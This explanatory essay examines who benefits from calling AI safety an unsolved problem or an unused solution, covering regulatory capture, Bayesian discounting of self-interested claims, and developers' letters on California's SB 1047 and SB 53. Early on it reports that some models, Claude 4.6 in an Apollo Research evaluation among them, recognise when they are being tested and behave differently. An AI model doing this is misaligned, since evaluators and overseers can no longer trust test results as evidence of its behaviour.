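# Who gains from calling AI safety an unsolved problem or an unused solution: the incentives of developers, legislators, researchers and advocates

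## The two framings and what each group can gain from them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. Much of the public argument about it concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People disagree about how large the danger is and what stands in the way of reducing it. Two common views of the main obstacle are that it is a lack of knowledge (the knowledge-gap framing) and that it is a failure to apply known measures (the adoption-gap framing).

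Calling AI safety an unsolved problem implies that more research is needed, while calling it an unused solution implies that companies should be pressed to adopt it, usually by law. Each framing is also convenient for some group, which raises the suspicion that people choose between them for reasons other than the evidence.

Testing is a clear example of a knowledge gap. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before they release it, but some recent models can detect a test and act differently during it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model's output mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the results could not be reliable evidence of alignment, meaning that the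 model behaves as its makers intend. More diligence would not have solved this, because researchers are still trying to design a test that such a model cannot detect.

Safeguards against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are an example of an adoption gap. Developers can filter abuse material out of training data, and tools exist to detect it and to label AI-made images. Bengio and colleagues called the science here "comparatively mature" and said the main constraints were standardisation and adoption. They also cited the need for safeguards that users cannot remove from a model, which is partly a research problem, so even this example is not purely an adoption gap.

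So both framings can be true of different risks, and the Singapore document contains both. Its contributors, more than 100 people from companies, governments, universities and civil society, wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They also asked for faster investment in research. Attracting that investment was a stated purpose of the meeting behind the document, which may have given contributors a reason to list so many open problems.

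The closest published match to this pair of terms comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' safety policies with risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They suggested that weak corporate oversight may be an "adoption problem", because board risk committees, risk officers and internal audit have a long history in other industries. Weak risk analysis may be an "innovation problem", because there may be no mature method to adopt. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) used three categories: a lack of scientific consensus, a clash with established risk management, and poor implementation where consensus exists. The second category fits neither framing well, because a mature method may exist, for medical devices for example,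 that frontier AI does not fit.

Informed people can classify the same omission as a failure to adopt existing methods or as a gap in knowledge, which leaves a speaker room to pick the convenient label. For example, company policies tend not to define risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) treated this as a failure of adoption. It counted the omission among the ways in which company policies depart from normal risk management without clear justification, and offered a ready-made framework for companies to use. But according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), clear methods for defining acceptable risk, or for linking it to what a model can do, do not yet exist, which makes the same omission a knowledge gap. Stelling and colleagues, with Campos among the co-authors, tentatively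 put it on the innovation side too.

### Hazard knowledge and remedy knowledge

People in these debates often say that "the science is immature." This can mean that too little is known about whether and how an AI system could cause serious harm (hazard knowledge), or about which measures would prevent that harm (remedy knowledge).

Knowing about a hazard does not always mean knowing how to remedy it. The hazard of sexual deepfakes from openly released models, which anyone can download and modify, is well documented. Less is known about how to prevent them, because users can retrain a model until its safeguards disappear. Biological weapons looked closer to the reverse in 2025, when developers did not know the size of the hazard but could do something about it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounted that several developers could not rule out that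 their new models would help a novice build such a weapon, and released them with extra safeguards.

Gaps in knowledge about hazards can also go unnoticed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that during limited internal use, a model OpenAI had trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways that pre-release tests had not caught. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures.

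Calling AI safety an unsolved problem can support either postponing regulation or banning a product, depending on whether the hazard or the remedy is poorly understood. If nobody knows whether a hazard is real, the obvious measures are ones that produce information, such as mandatory testing or incident reports, and a sceptic can argue for waiting. If the hazard is clear but the remedy is not, waiting is much harder to defend. A legislator then has weak grounds for prescribing a particular safeguard, but could still make companies liable for harm or forbid the product.

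Bengio, Clare and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The first danger arises mostly because little is known about which remedies work, and the second because knowledge of the hazards arrives too late. They also found that the evidence is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. A claim about "the science" is therefore hard to assess unless it names a risk.

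Loss of control means AI systems operating beyond anyone's power to stop or correct them. For this risk, it is hard to separate knowing whether the hazard exists from knowing whether a safeguard works, because developers use much the same tests for both. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, developers can't trust the results for either purpose.

### Promises and safety frameworks

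Both framings draw on a small set of company documents. In July 2023 seven companies made public promises at the White House. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), listed them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. Among them are:

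- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to bring out dangerous behaviour;
- protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- giving users a way to recognise AI-generated images and sound;
- publishing reports on what new models can and cannot do.

Where the promises mention particular models, they cover only ones more powerful than any then on the market. The companies meant them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Such promises are called voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises by developers that no law enforces, though a company that breaks one could still face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and the White House, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional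 Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the promises as a bridge to government action. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already welcomed them as a first step that had to lead to binding rules, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The July text already combines the two framings. One paragraph includes the companies' promise to red-team their models and describes safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry".

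At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each committed to publish a safety framework before the next summit and to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The signatories affirmed "current best practices" but, citing the evolving state of the science, reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. More organisations signed later, according to the UK Government's page of the same title (2024).

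A safety framework is a developer's published policy on what the developer tests for and which safeguards follow from the results. It usually centers on if-then commitments. The company starts with a possible disaster, such as a novice using the model to make a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would give that novice meaningful help, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies the protections stated in the framework, such as tighter security around the weights or closer monitoring of users. If those protections fall short, the company is supposed to stop.

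METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, counted twelve companies with one as of December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). All twelve policies described safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

Legislators have since codified part of this, which means turning a practice that companies follow or have promised into a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that commits them to giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

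### Who can use which framing

The groups in the dispute want different things from these documents. The table lists what each group could gain from each framing, whether or not anyone in the group has argued for that framing.

| Group | Use of the knowledge-gap framing | Use of the adoption-gap framing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Nobody has settled what works, so the state should not prescribe it | Existing practice proves responsibility, so a law is unnecessary, or cheap to obey and a burden mainly on laxer rivals |
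| Legislators | A reason to fund research, to require disclosure in place of specific safeguards, or to wait | Company promises supply a ready-made standard, and a company can hardly call its own promise impossible |
| Researchers | An unsolved problem needs funding and people who can work on it | Demand grows for the audits, tests and frameworks that researchers have already designed |
| Advocates | If nobody can make a system safe, nobody should build it | Companies neglect what they could do today, so they deserve blame and need rules |

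Every group can gain from either framing, and can use the same framing to argue for opposite conclusions. A developer that says "we already do this" can be arguing that no law is needed, since good conduct exists without one, or that a law would cost little. Anthropic (2025) made the second argument when it endorsed SB 53, saying the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. The company added that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. A firm that already pays for these practices gains when its rivals must pay for them too, though the argument about competition may also be correct.

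Senator Scott Wiener's office made nearly the same case from the legislator's side in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. The office said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" and so creates a level playing field. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic presented it as a guarantee that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments. OpenAI (2026) published a document matching its existing practices to Californian and European duties, and noted that some of its internal practices went beyond them. A reader could take that as evidence that the rules are easy to meet, or that the company never needed them.

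The claim that nobody knows how to make AI safe can support at least as wide a range of positions as the claim that solutions go unused. The Singapore contributors use it to support a request for research money. In a letter on SB 1047, an earlier California bill, Anthropic (2024) used it to argue that the state should not yet prescribe safeguards, while also calling its own safety framework effective. These two positions are compatible, because a practice can work for the company that devised it and still be too unsettled to impose on everyone. Advocates of a halt use the same claim to argue that development should stop.

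The three conclusions differ mostly in a further premise that the speaker may leave unstated. The case for a halt requires confidence that the hazard is serious as well as doubt about the remedy, while the case against prescribing safeguards requires only the doubt. The case for research money can rest on ignorance about either the hazard or the remedy, so it is the easiest of the three to combine with other positions.

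None of this shows that anyone chose their words for gain, since a claim can be both true and useful to the speaker. But people do make that accusation, and Spelda and Stritecky (2025) made a scholarly version of it against developers in *Security practices in AI development*. They argued that safety claims about large AI models became acceptable less because of the power of the safety tools than because of the practices companies built around them, such as routine red-teaming. They also argued that these practices served to support commercial development of systems whose trustworthiness nobody can guarantee.

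Similar accusations can be made against the other groups in the table. Researchers may dwell on what is unsolved because unsolved problems attract grants. Legislators may treat a company's promise as an adequate standard because it is the one they can enforce, and advocates may choose whichever framing supports the restrictions they already wanted. Each accusation is that the group's interests, rather than the evidence about AI systems, partly shaped what it said.

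## Theory: how interests could shape a framing, and what would show that they did

Interests can influence a debate without anyone saying anything false, because speakers choose which true things to mention. Communication researchers call this framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable in a text to promote an interpretation. That interpretation can cover what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what to do about it, though many texts cover only some of these.

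Suppose two people write about how AI companies manage risk. One stresses that some models can detect a safety test, attributes the problem to missing science, blames nobody in particular and recommends research. The other stresses that companies lack the internal audits long used elsewhere, attributes the problem to neglect, blames the companies and recommends a law. Both accounts can be accurate, even though each leaves out the facts the other relies on. Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as what a writer includes, because readers respond differently when they know little about the alternatives.

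The effect on readers can be large. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% chose the first. When the researchers described the same programmes by how many people would die, with 400 certain to die under the first, only 22% chose it.

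In that example, "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome, so neither can be wrong. The knowledge-gap and adoption-gap framings make different claims about what mainly holds AI safety back, and for a given risk the evidence can favour one of them. Everyone who writes about AI safety has to select which aspects to discuss, so using a frame is not in itself a sign of distortion.

### Three routes from interest to framing

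The most obvious way interests could shape a framing is through deliberate strategy. A company's lobbyist works out which description of the problem would lead to the law that costs the company least, and uses that description. The lobbyist may believe every sentence and still choose each one for its effect.

But Entman noted that people make framing judgements unconsciously as well as consciously, and an interest can influence those judgements without the person noticing. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people accept welcome evidence easily and search unwelcome evidence for flaws, while sincerely trying to be fair. An engineer whose shares will rise if a model goes on sale might read a worrying test result and notice mainly the test's weaknesses.

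Interests can also shape a debate by selecting who takes part, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 specialists are evenly split on whether current safety tests are good enough to write into law. A company that opposes such a law hires ten of them for its policy team, all from the half who think the tests aren't good enough. Each of the ten is sincere, held the view before being hired, and may be right. But an outsider can't learn from their agreement what the field as a whole thinks. Funders who choose among grant applicants and journalists who choose whom to quote can have the same effect.

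All three routes can produce identical statements, so a statement alone doesn't show which route led to it, or whether any interest did. For example, an open letter might say that the science of AI testing is too immature for detailed legal requirements. A lobbyist might sign it because it may delay a law, an engineer because every test result against the company's product has seemed flawed, and a newly hired academic because they have believed it for ten years. A fourth person with nothing at stake might sign after reading the research carefully.

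Real data have the same problem. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) asked interest groups involved in 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents whether the process had served the regulated industry at the public's expense. Groups involved in the same decision disagreed, even when given a common definition of capture, and those that had not got what they wanted were more likely to say yes. Yackee drew on research into self-serving bias, a form of motivated reasoning, but also raised the possibility that groups make the accusation strategically to discredit rules they dislike. The losing groups may also sometimes be right, since an industry that controls its regulator will make other groups lose. People who accuse AI developers of shaping regulation in their own favor may have the same bias.

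### Regulatory capture and the evidence for it

Yackee asked about regulatory capture, the steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the interests of a particular group, usually the regulated industry. Framing matters to capture because legislators' beliefs about the science affect the rules they write. In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Thomas Metcalf (2025) argued that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that few authors had described the danger in detail. Metcalf says capture happens when organisations with economic or political power use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly.

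Several features of AI could make capture easier. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) noted that the technology advances faster than evidence of its effects, so regulators may have little independent research to rely on. Regulators often depend on expertise that the firms they regulate are best placed to produce. Those firms also control much of the data and computing power that research needs, and pay for some of the academic work. Tran and colleagues cite an argument by Yew and Judge that links capture to framing, in which technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour the firms.

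An older economic argument holds that in any industry with a few large companies, a rule can be worth a great deal to each company while its cost to the public is spread so thinly that few people organise against it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) used this reasoning to predict that firms such as Google and Facebook would shape the rules meant to constrain them. The article recommends relying mostly on existing general law, partly because legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it. So even someone who distrusts the industry can cite a knowledge gap as a reason to oppose new regulation. Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules or none, an outcome that AI policy experts have raised in interviews.

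Capture is much easier to suspect than to show. The economist George Stigler encouraged researchers to infer a policy's purpose from who gains by it. But almost any policy moves money from some people to others, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so a search for winners is nearly certain to find some. Every group can likewise gain from either framing of AI safety, so the fact that a group benefits from a statement is very weak evidence of why anyone made it.

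Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a stricter standard. Someone who alleges capture should provide:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for critics to show it to be wrong;
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- evidence that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

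Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has been especially critical of arguments that rest on a match between a rule and an industry's wishes. Decades of research have found such matches, but according to *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), few of these studies could rule out other explanations, such as that officials were legitimately representing an industry or that its interests coincided with the public's.

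California's SB 53 made it a legal duty to publish frameworks, which Anthropic already did. The match could be a sign of influence, but it could equally mean that the practice is good for the public and that legislators looked to what developers already did for a workable rule. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would have to say what a better law would have contained and show that developers worked to keep those provisions out.

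Other researchers apply the word "capture" more freely. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* matched news reports to a list of known patterns of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to serve corporations rather than people. Such matches can help researchers decide what to investigate, but a report of industry pressure does not establish that the pressure changed a rule. The disagreement over what counts as capture is partly about values. Coglianese argued in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that what people see as capture depends on their definition, on what they assume would otherwise have happened, and on what they want from regulation.

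Carpenter and Moss define capture as intentional, which fits deliberate strategy but not motivated reasoning or selection, where nobody sets out to mislead. Interests could therefore shape what a whole field says about AI safety without capture as they define it. Carpenter made a similar point in an essay on ProMarket, an economics website. He doubts that universities are as good at judging capture as they might seem, because they increasingly depend on corporate and government money and no discipline is immune to unconscious bias.

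### What a self-interested claim is worth

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit when people believe that the alarms save lives, and the belief is still true. Similarly, a developer may be right that the science is immature even though it would save money if legislators agreed.

A speaker's interests matter most when the audience has to take the speaker's word. If a developer publishes the test results behind its claim, outsiders can examine them whatever its motives were, though they would still want to know what it left out. Tran and colleagues describe research by Furnas and colleagues, which found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by US congressional committees and think tanks were cited on both sides of the party divide. Every citation could be accurate, and each side could still give its readers a partial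 picture.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to work out how far to discount a self-interested statement. It compares how likely the speaker would be to make the statement if it were true with how likely they would be to make it if it were false. The numbers in the following examples are made up for illustration.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that safety practices are too unsettled to enforce. A firm that opposes new rules then says that they are too unsettled. It would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and, because it dislikes the rules anyway, with probability 0.7 if it were false. The reader's new belief should be:

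(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56

The statement raises the reader's belief only from 50% to about 56%. It is weak evidence for the claim, and a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the claim is false. The firm's silence would be more informative. On the same numbers, the firm would stay silent with probability 0.1 if practices were too unsettled and 0.3 if they were not, so silence would lower the reader's belief to 25%.

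More firms making the same statement might add little. Ten of them would raise the reader's belief to about 93% if each had judged the matter independently, but if all ten signed their trade association's letter, their evidence is closer to that of one statement than of ten.

A statement against interest is a claim that would cost the speaker something if others acted on it. Suppose the reader now starts at 50% on whether safety practices are ready to mandate, and a firm that the mandate would bind says that they are. Even if this were true, the firm might prefer to keep quiet, so the probability of the statement is only 0.4. If it were false, the firm would have very little reason to say it, and the probability is 0.05. The new belief is:

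(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.20 / 0.225 ≈ 0.89

The reader's estimate rises from 50% to about 89%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is eight to one here and only about 1.3 to one for the firm that opposed the rules.

### When an apparent cost is an advantage

The 89% depends on the mandate really being costly to the firm. Companies sometimes benefit from rules that appear to burden them, usually because the rules burden others more. A large developer can spread the cost of a compliance team over billions in revenue, but a start-up cannot. Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage by stoking fear of AI.

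Carpenter and Moss discuss two well-known examples from other industries and doubt that either is as conclusive as people have assumed. In one, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president in 1892 advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He argued that the commission regulating railroads satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and could protect the companies from harsher laws. The letter is good evidence of why a firm might welcome a regulator, but it contains only one interested observer's prediction, so it is poor evidence of how the commission later behaved.

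The other example is a US workplace limit on cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the rule once they had complied with it. He presumed they now valued the rule because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answered that the rule could also have lasted because of inertia, the difficulty of changing American law, or public support.

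Companies that profit from a rule may be on the same side as people who want it for moral reasons. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists wanted on moral grounds and which spared bootleggers a day of legal competition. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison may explain why such a coalition forms, but the bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about alcohol.

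A developer could also gain when a rule falls on its customers. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models a game between a company that makes a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. If minimum safety requirements are badly designed, the first company can free-ride on what the law requires of the second, and overall safety can fall. In the same game, better-designed rules improve safety and leave both companies better off. So a developer's support for regulation may be self-interested even when the regulation is good.

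A company can also give up little by supporting a bill, for instance when the bill is unlikely to pass or the company already does what it requires. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was only partly against its interest, because it mainly gave up the freedom to stop practices it already followed.

A hidden advantage can greatly change the Bayesian calculation. Suppose the mandate would hurt the firm's rivals more than the firm itself. The firm might then call the practices ready with probability 0.6 if they were and 0.4 if they were not. Its statement would raise the reader's belief that they were ready from 50% to only 60%, close to the result for the firm that opposed rules.

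### Four tests

Someone's reasons for making a statement are rarely clear from the statement alone, but they can become clear from what that person says and does over several years. The table shows the pattern to expect under each of the three routes and when a speaker is simply following the evidence.

| Test | Deliberate strategy | Motivated reasoning | Selection | Following the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
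| Does the framing vary with the audience? | Yes, to suit each audience | Mostly no | Not for individuals, though an organisation can send different people | Not when the risk and the question are the same |
| Does it change when the stakes change? | Yes, often quickly | Yes, with sincerely held new reasons | Individuals keep their views, but different people get hired or quoted | No |
| Does it change when the evidence changes? | Only when that is useful | Faster for welcome evidence than for unwelcome | Individuals may change their minds and then lose their platform | Yes, in either direction |
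| Does conduct match it? | Often not, where matching would be expensive | Usually, with excuses for exceptions | Usually for individuals, less reliably for their employer | Yes, as far as circumstances allow |

A company that tells investors its safeguards are reliable, but tells legislators that nobody knows how to build reliable safeguards, is probably choosing its words to suit each audience. The comparison is fair only if both statements concern the same risk and the same standard of reliability. Internal documents are especially useful evidence because their writers had no outside audience to persuade.

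A change in stakes is most informative when the evidence stays the same. An amendment that exempts one company from a bill changes that company's stakes with little change in the evidence, and a change of job can do the same for a researcher. If a researcher turns against regulation soon after joining a developer, strategy or motivated reasoning becomes a more plausible explanation, though the researcher may also have learned something inside the company. If the researcher had held that view for years before joining, the job cannot have caused it, but the view may have helped them get the job.

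Someone who opposes mandatory testing because models can detect the tests should become less opposed if researchers build a test that models cannot detect. It would be suspicious if they moved straight to a different objection instead. A slow change of mind is harder to interpret, because people who start out more confident can reasonably need more evidence. Interpreting it is easier if the speaker said beforehand how much evidence would be enough.

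Conduct is often the most persuasive evidence, because acting on a claim is harder than making it. A developer that calls a practice ready for legislation should normally be following it already, and one that calls its own tests unreliable should not base a release on them alone. But competition can explain some mismatches between words and conduct. A safety measure that delays a product puts a company at less of a disadvantage when every rival must take it too, so a company can sincerely want a rule that it will not follow alone. A broken promise hurts a company's credibility more if the company had said it would act whatever its rivals did.

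## What developers wrote: existing practice as proof of responsibility, immature science as an objection

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans that met state standards. It would have let the state sue over an inadequate plan before any harm occurred. Developers' letters about the bill are useful evidence because the companies had to say what they wanted changed and why, so readers can check whether the reasons support the requests.

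The most detailed of them is one that Anthropic sent on 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the committee then considering the bill. Anthropic declined to support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if legislators made every change on a long list. It made three claims that matter here:

- Its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had proved to be "an effective means of managing the risks" of increasingly capable AI, at a reasonable cost.
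- AI safety was a nascent field in which best practices were still "the subject of original scientific research".
- Private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, so some regulation was necessary.

Calling the framework effective implies that a workable measure exists and that other companies could use it, which fits the adoption-gap framing. The description of the field as nascent fits the knowledge-gap framing. The claim about incentives would explain why a company might neglect a measure that works.

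### The changes Anthropic wanted

Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties for inadequate safety measures before any harm has occurred. It wanted the law to rely on deterrence instead. Companies would choose their own safety measures and face liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. The table lists the most important changes.

| Subject | SB 1047 in July 2024 | Change Anthropic wanted | Reason it gave |
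|---|---|---|---|
| Content of safety plans | Plans had to meet state standards, such as tests giving "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | Companies must publish a plan but decide what is in it | Nobody has established best practices |
| Penalties before harm | Large penalties for inadequate plans | Penalties only for failing to write, publish or follow a plan, for false statements about it, or for an imminent catastrophic risk | The state might be wrong about what works |
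| Liability after a catastrophe | No clause linking liability to the quality of the plan | Courts consider the plan's quality when deciding whether the company took reasonable care | Companies gain a reason to find measures that work |
| Oversight | A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division | No new agency | The agency would have a vague mandate and no experience of building such models |
| Test procedures | Precise enough for outsiders to reproduce | Looser requirements | Early rules could lock the industry into poor methods |
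| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | A short deadline distracts people who are handling the incident |
| Whistleblowers | Protection extends to contractors | Protection for direct employees, on a narrower range of subjects | Broad rules could expose trade secrets |

The immaturity of the science supports the requests about safety plans, early penalties, test procedures and the new agency, but not the longer reporting deadline or the narrower whistleblower protection. Anthropic did not say that it supported those last two.

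Nearly all of these changes would have made the law cheaper or less risky for Anthropic. The exception was the proposed liability clause, under which a company with a defective plan could have shared responsibility for a catastrophe even if somebody else had misused its model. Anthropic called this the core of its proposal and justified it by saying that developers can train a model to refuse destructive requests, whereas a laptop manufacturer can't stop a terrorist from using a laptop.

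### Whether the claims conflict

Anthropic's claims are logically consistent, since a framework can suit one company and still make a poor law. Anthropic reported that its leaders spent months drafting the policy, but that the first product launch still exposed many ambiguities. A company can clarify its own policy within days, but changing a statute or a state standard can take months or years. So "effective" could describe a policy together with the people who keep revising it, while a law would copy only the text.

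The claim about incentives can also be consistent with this. If companies know more than the state about which measures work but have too little reason to use them, a sensible law might give them a reason and let them choose the measures, roughly as liability does.

But the evidence for "effective" was thin, and Anthropic would hardly have accepted similar evidence from a state agency. The policy was less than a year old, and Anthropic had applied it to two major launches. It also wrote that existing AI systems were in most cases not yet capable of catastrophic harm. The launches could show that the company was able to follow its policy without too great a burden, but not that the policy would contain a model capable of causing a catastrophe, because there had probably been no such model.

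Immature science also weakens the liability that Anthropic proposed in place of state standards. A company would have been liable if its plan fell short of "best practices or relevant standards" and the shortfall materially contributed to a catastrophe. If nobody had established best practices, victims would have struggled to prove that a plan fell short of them. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies experimented, which is plausible, but until then a court would have had little more basis than an agency for judging a plan.

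Liability has another weakness when the possible harm is very large, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a catastrophe would cost the public $500 billion and the company responsible could pay at most $50 billion. A safeguard costing $100 million would lower the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefits are:

- to the public: 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million
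- to the company, in liability avoided: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

The public gains five times what the safeguard costs, but the company gains only half its cost, so a company that cared only about liability wouldn't buy it. Enforcement before harm occurs is one way to close that gap, so Anthropic's claim that private incentives are inadequate also supports the kind of enforcement it opposed.

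A critic could therefore say that Anthropic made each claim where it supported a less demanding law. It called its framework effective while arguing that a requirement to have such a framework would be a light burden, and called the field nascent while arguing against state standards. If it had made the claims the other way round, legislators could have asked why it was releasing models if its framework might not work, or why they shouldn't require best practices if everyone knew what those were.

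The claim about private incentives fits this reading less well. It was an argument for regulating Anthropic, and a company interested only in weakening the bill could have left it out. The critic might reply that the concession may have done Anthropic little harm, since it made the rest of the letter more persuasive and the resulting law would have bound rivals too. Still, a company trying to avoid regulation altogether would more likely have said that its existing practices made a law unnecessary.

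### The same immaturity as a reason to regulate

In August, legislators adopted many of Anthropic's changes. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and greatly narrowed pre-harm enforcement. On 21 August Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that Anthropic now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

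Amodei repeated that AI safety was a nascent field. This time he argued that its immaturity was a reason both to avoid legislating too prescriptively or too early and to push companies to invest in safety science, not only in more powerful systems. The bill would push them by requiring a safety plan and making its quality matter in court, so they would have to work out which risks their models might create and how to reduce them.

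The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different rules. If nobody knows which tests work, a law that prescribes particular tests may prescribe the wrong ones, while a law that rewards companies for finding better tests could help close that gap in knowledge. The letter also complains of an adoption gap in the rest of the industry, where some companies still had no safety plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results.

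Anthropic still objected that a state agency could set binding requirements for the auditors who would check companies' compliance, and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred. It thought these burdens were probably manageable if officials used their powers carefully.

The bill changed a great deal in the four weeks between the two letters, while the science of AI safety could have changed little. Anthropic's position shifted with the bill, which suggests that its July objections were to particular provisions and were not a cover for opposing any law. The shift is weaker evidence that the company believed the reasons it gave, because the same amendments also reduced its costs.

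Amodei also said that prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might make more sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. The two-year mark was August 2026. If the company still opposes prescriptive rules in late 2027, it should be able to say which practices remain unsettled.

OpenAI had described the science in similar terms earlier. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes its response to a 2023 request for comment, which called risk and capability evaluations "nascent" and suggested that governments focus on maturing them. These evaluations mainly measure what a model could do, so OpenAI was describing a gap in hazard knowledge. Anthropic's letters were more about remedy knowledge, since they concerned which practices would prevent a catastrophe.

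When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, it relied mainly on arguments that don't depend on the science being immature. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government, partly for national security reasons. He warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. A company can oppose a bill on many grounds, so one that says "the science is nascent" isn't necessarily more hostile to regulation than one that doesn't.

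### Existing practice as a reason to support SB 53

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next attempt, partly because it would turn practices that many developers already followed into law. Amodei told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the bill would require companies to be transparent about how they test for catastrophic risks, which Anthropic "actually already does". He added that Anthropic had done this while growing quickly and making a profit, so other large companies could do it too.

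This is a better use of existing practice as evidence than the "effective" claim of July 2024. Two launches could provide little evidence about whether a framework prevents catastrophes, but when a company has grown while publishing test results for several years, that is good evidence that it can afford to publish them.

SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024. It requires companies to write and publish their own frameworks, fines them for breaking those frameworks, and gives them 15 days to report a serious incident. Anthropic praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had plagued the previous year's effort. But according to KQED, Wiener said he wrote the bill to match the recommendations of a working group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047.

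Anthropic's description of SB 1047 had become harsher, however. Amodei told KQED that the field was moving so fast that "all these precise tests" would soon have been out of date. That is a reasonable criticism of the July version, but in August 2024 he had written that the amended bill left the details of safety plans to the companies, and that his worries about the fast-moving field had been "greatly reduced". The later account makes SB 53 look like a bigger improvement than it was. Amodei may have been remembering the original bill, and he did call the company's feelings about SB 1047 mixed, which fits the August letter.

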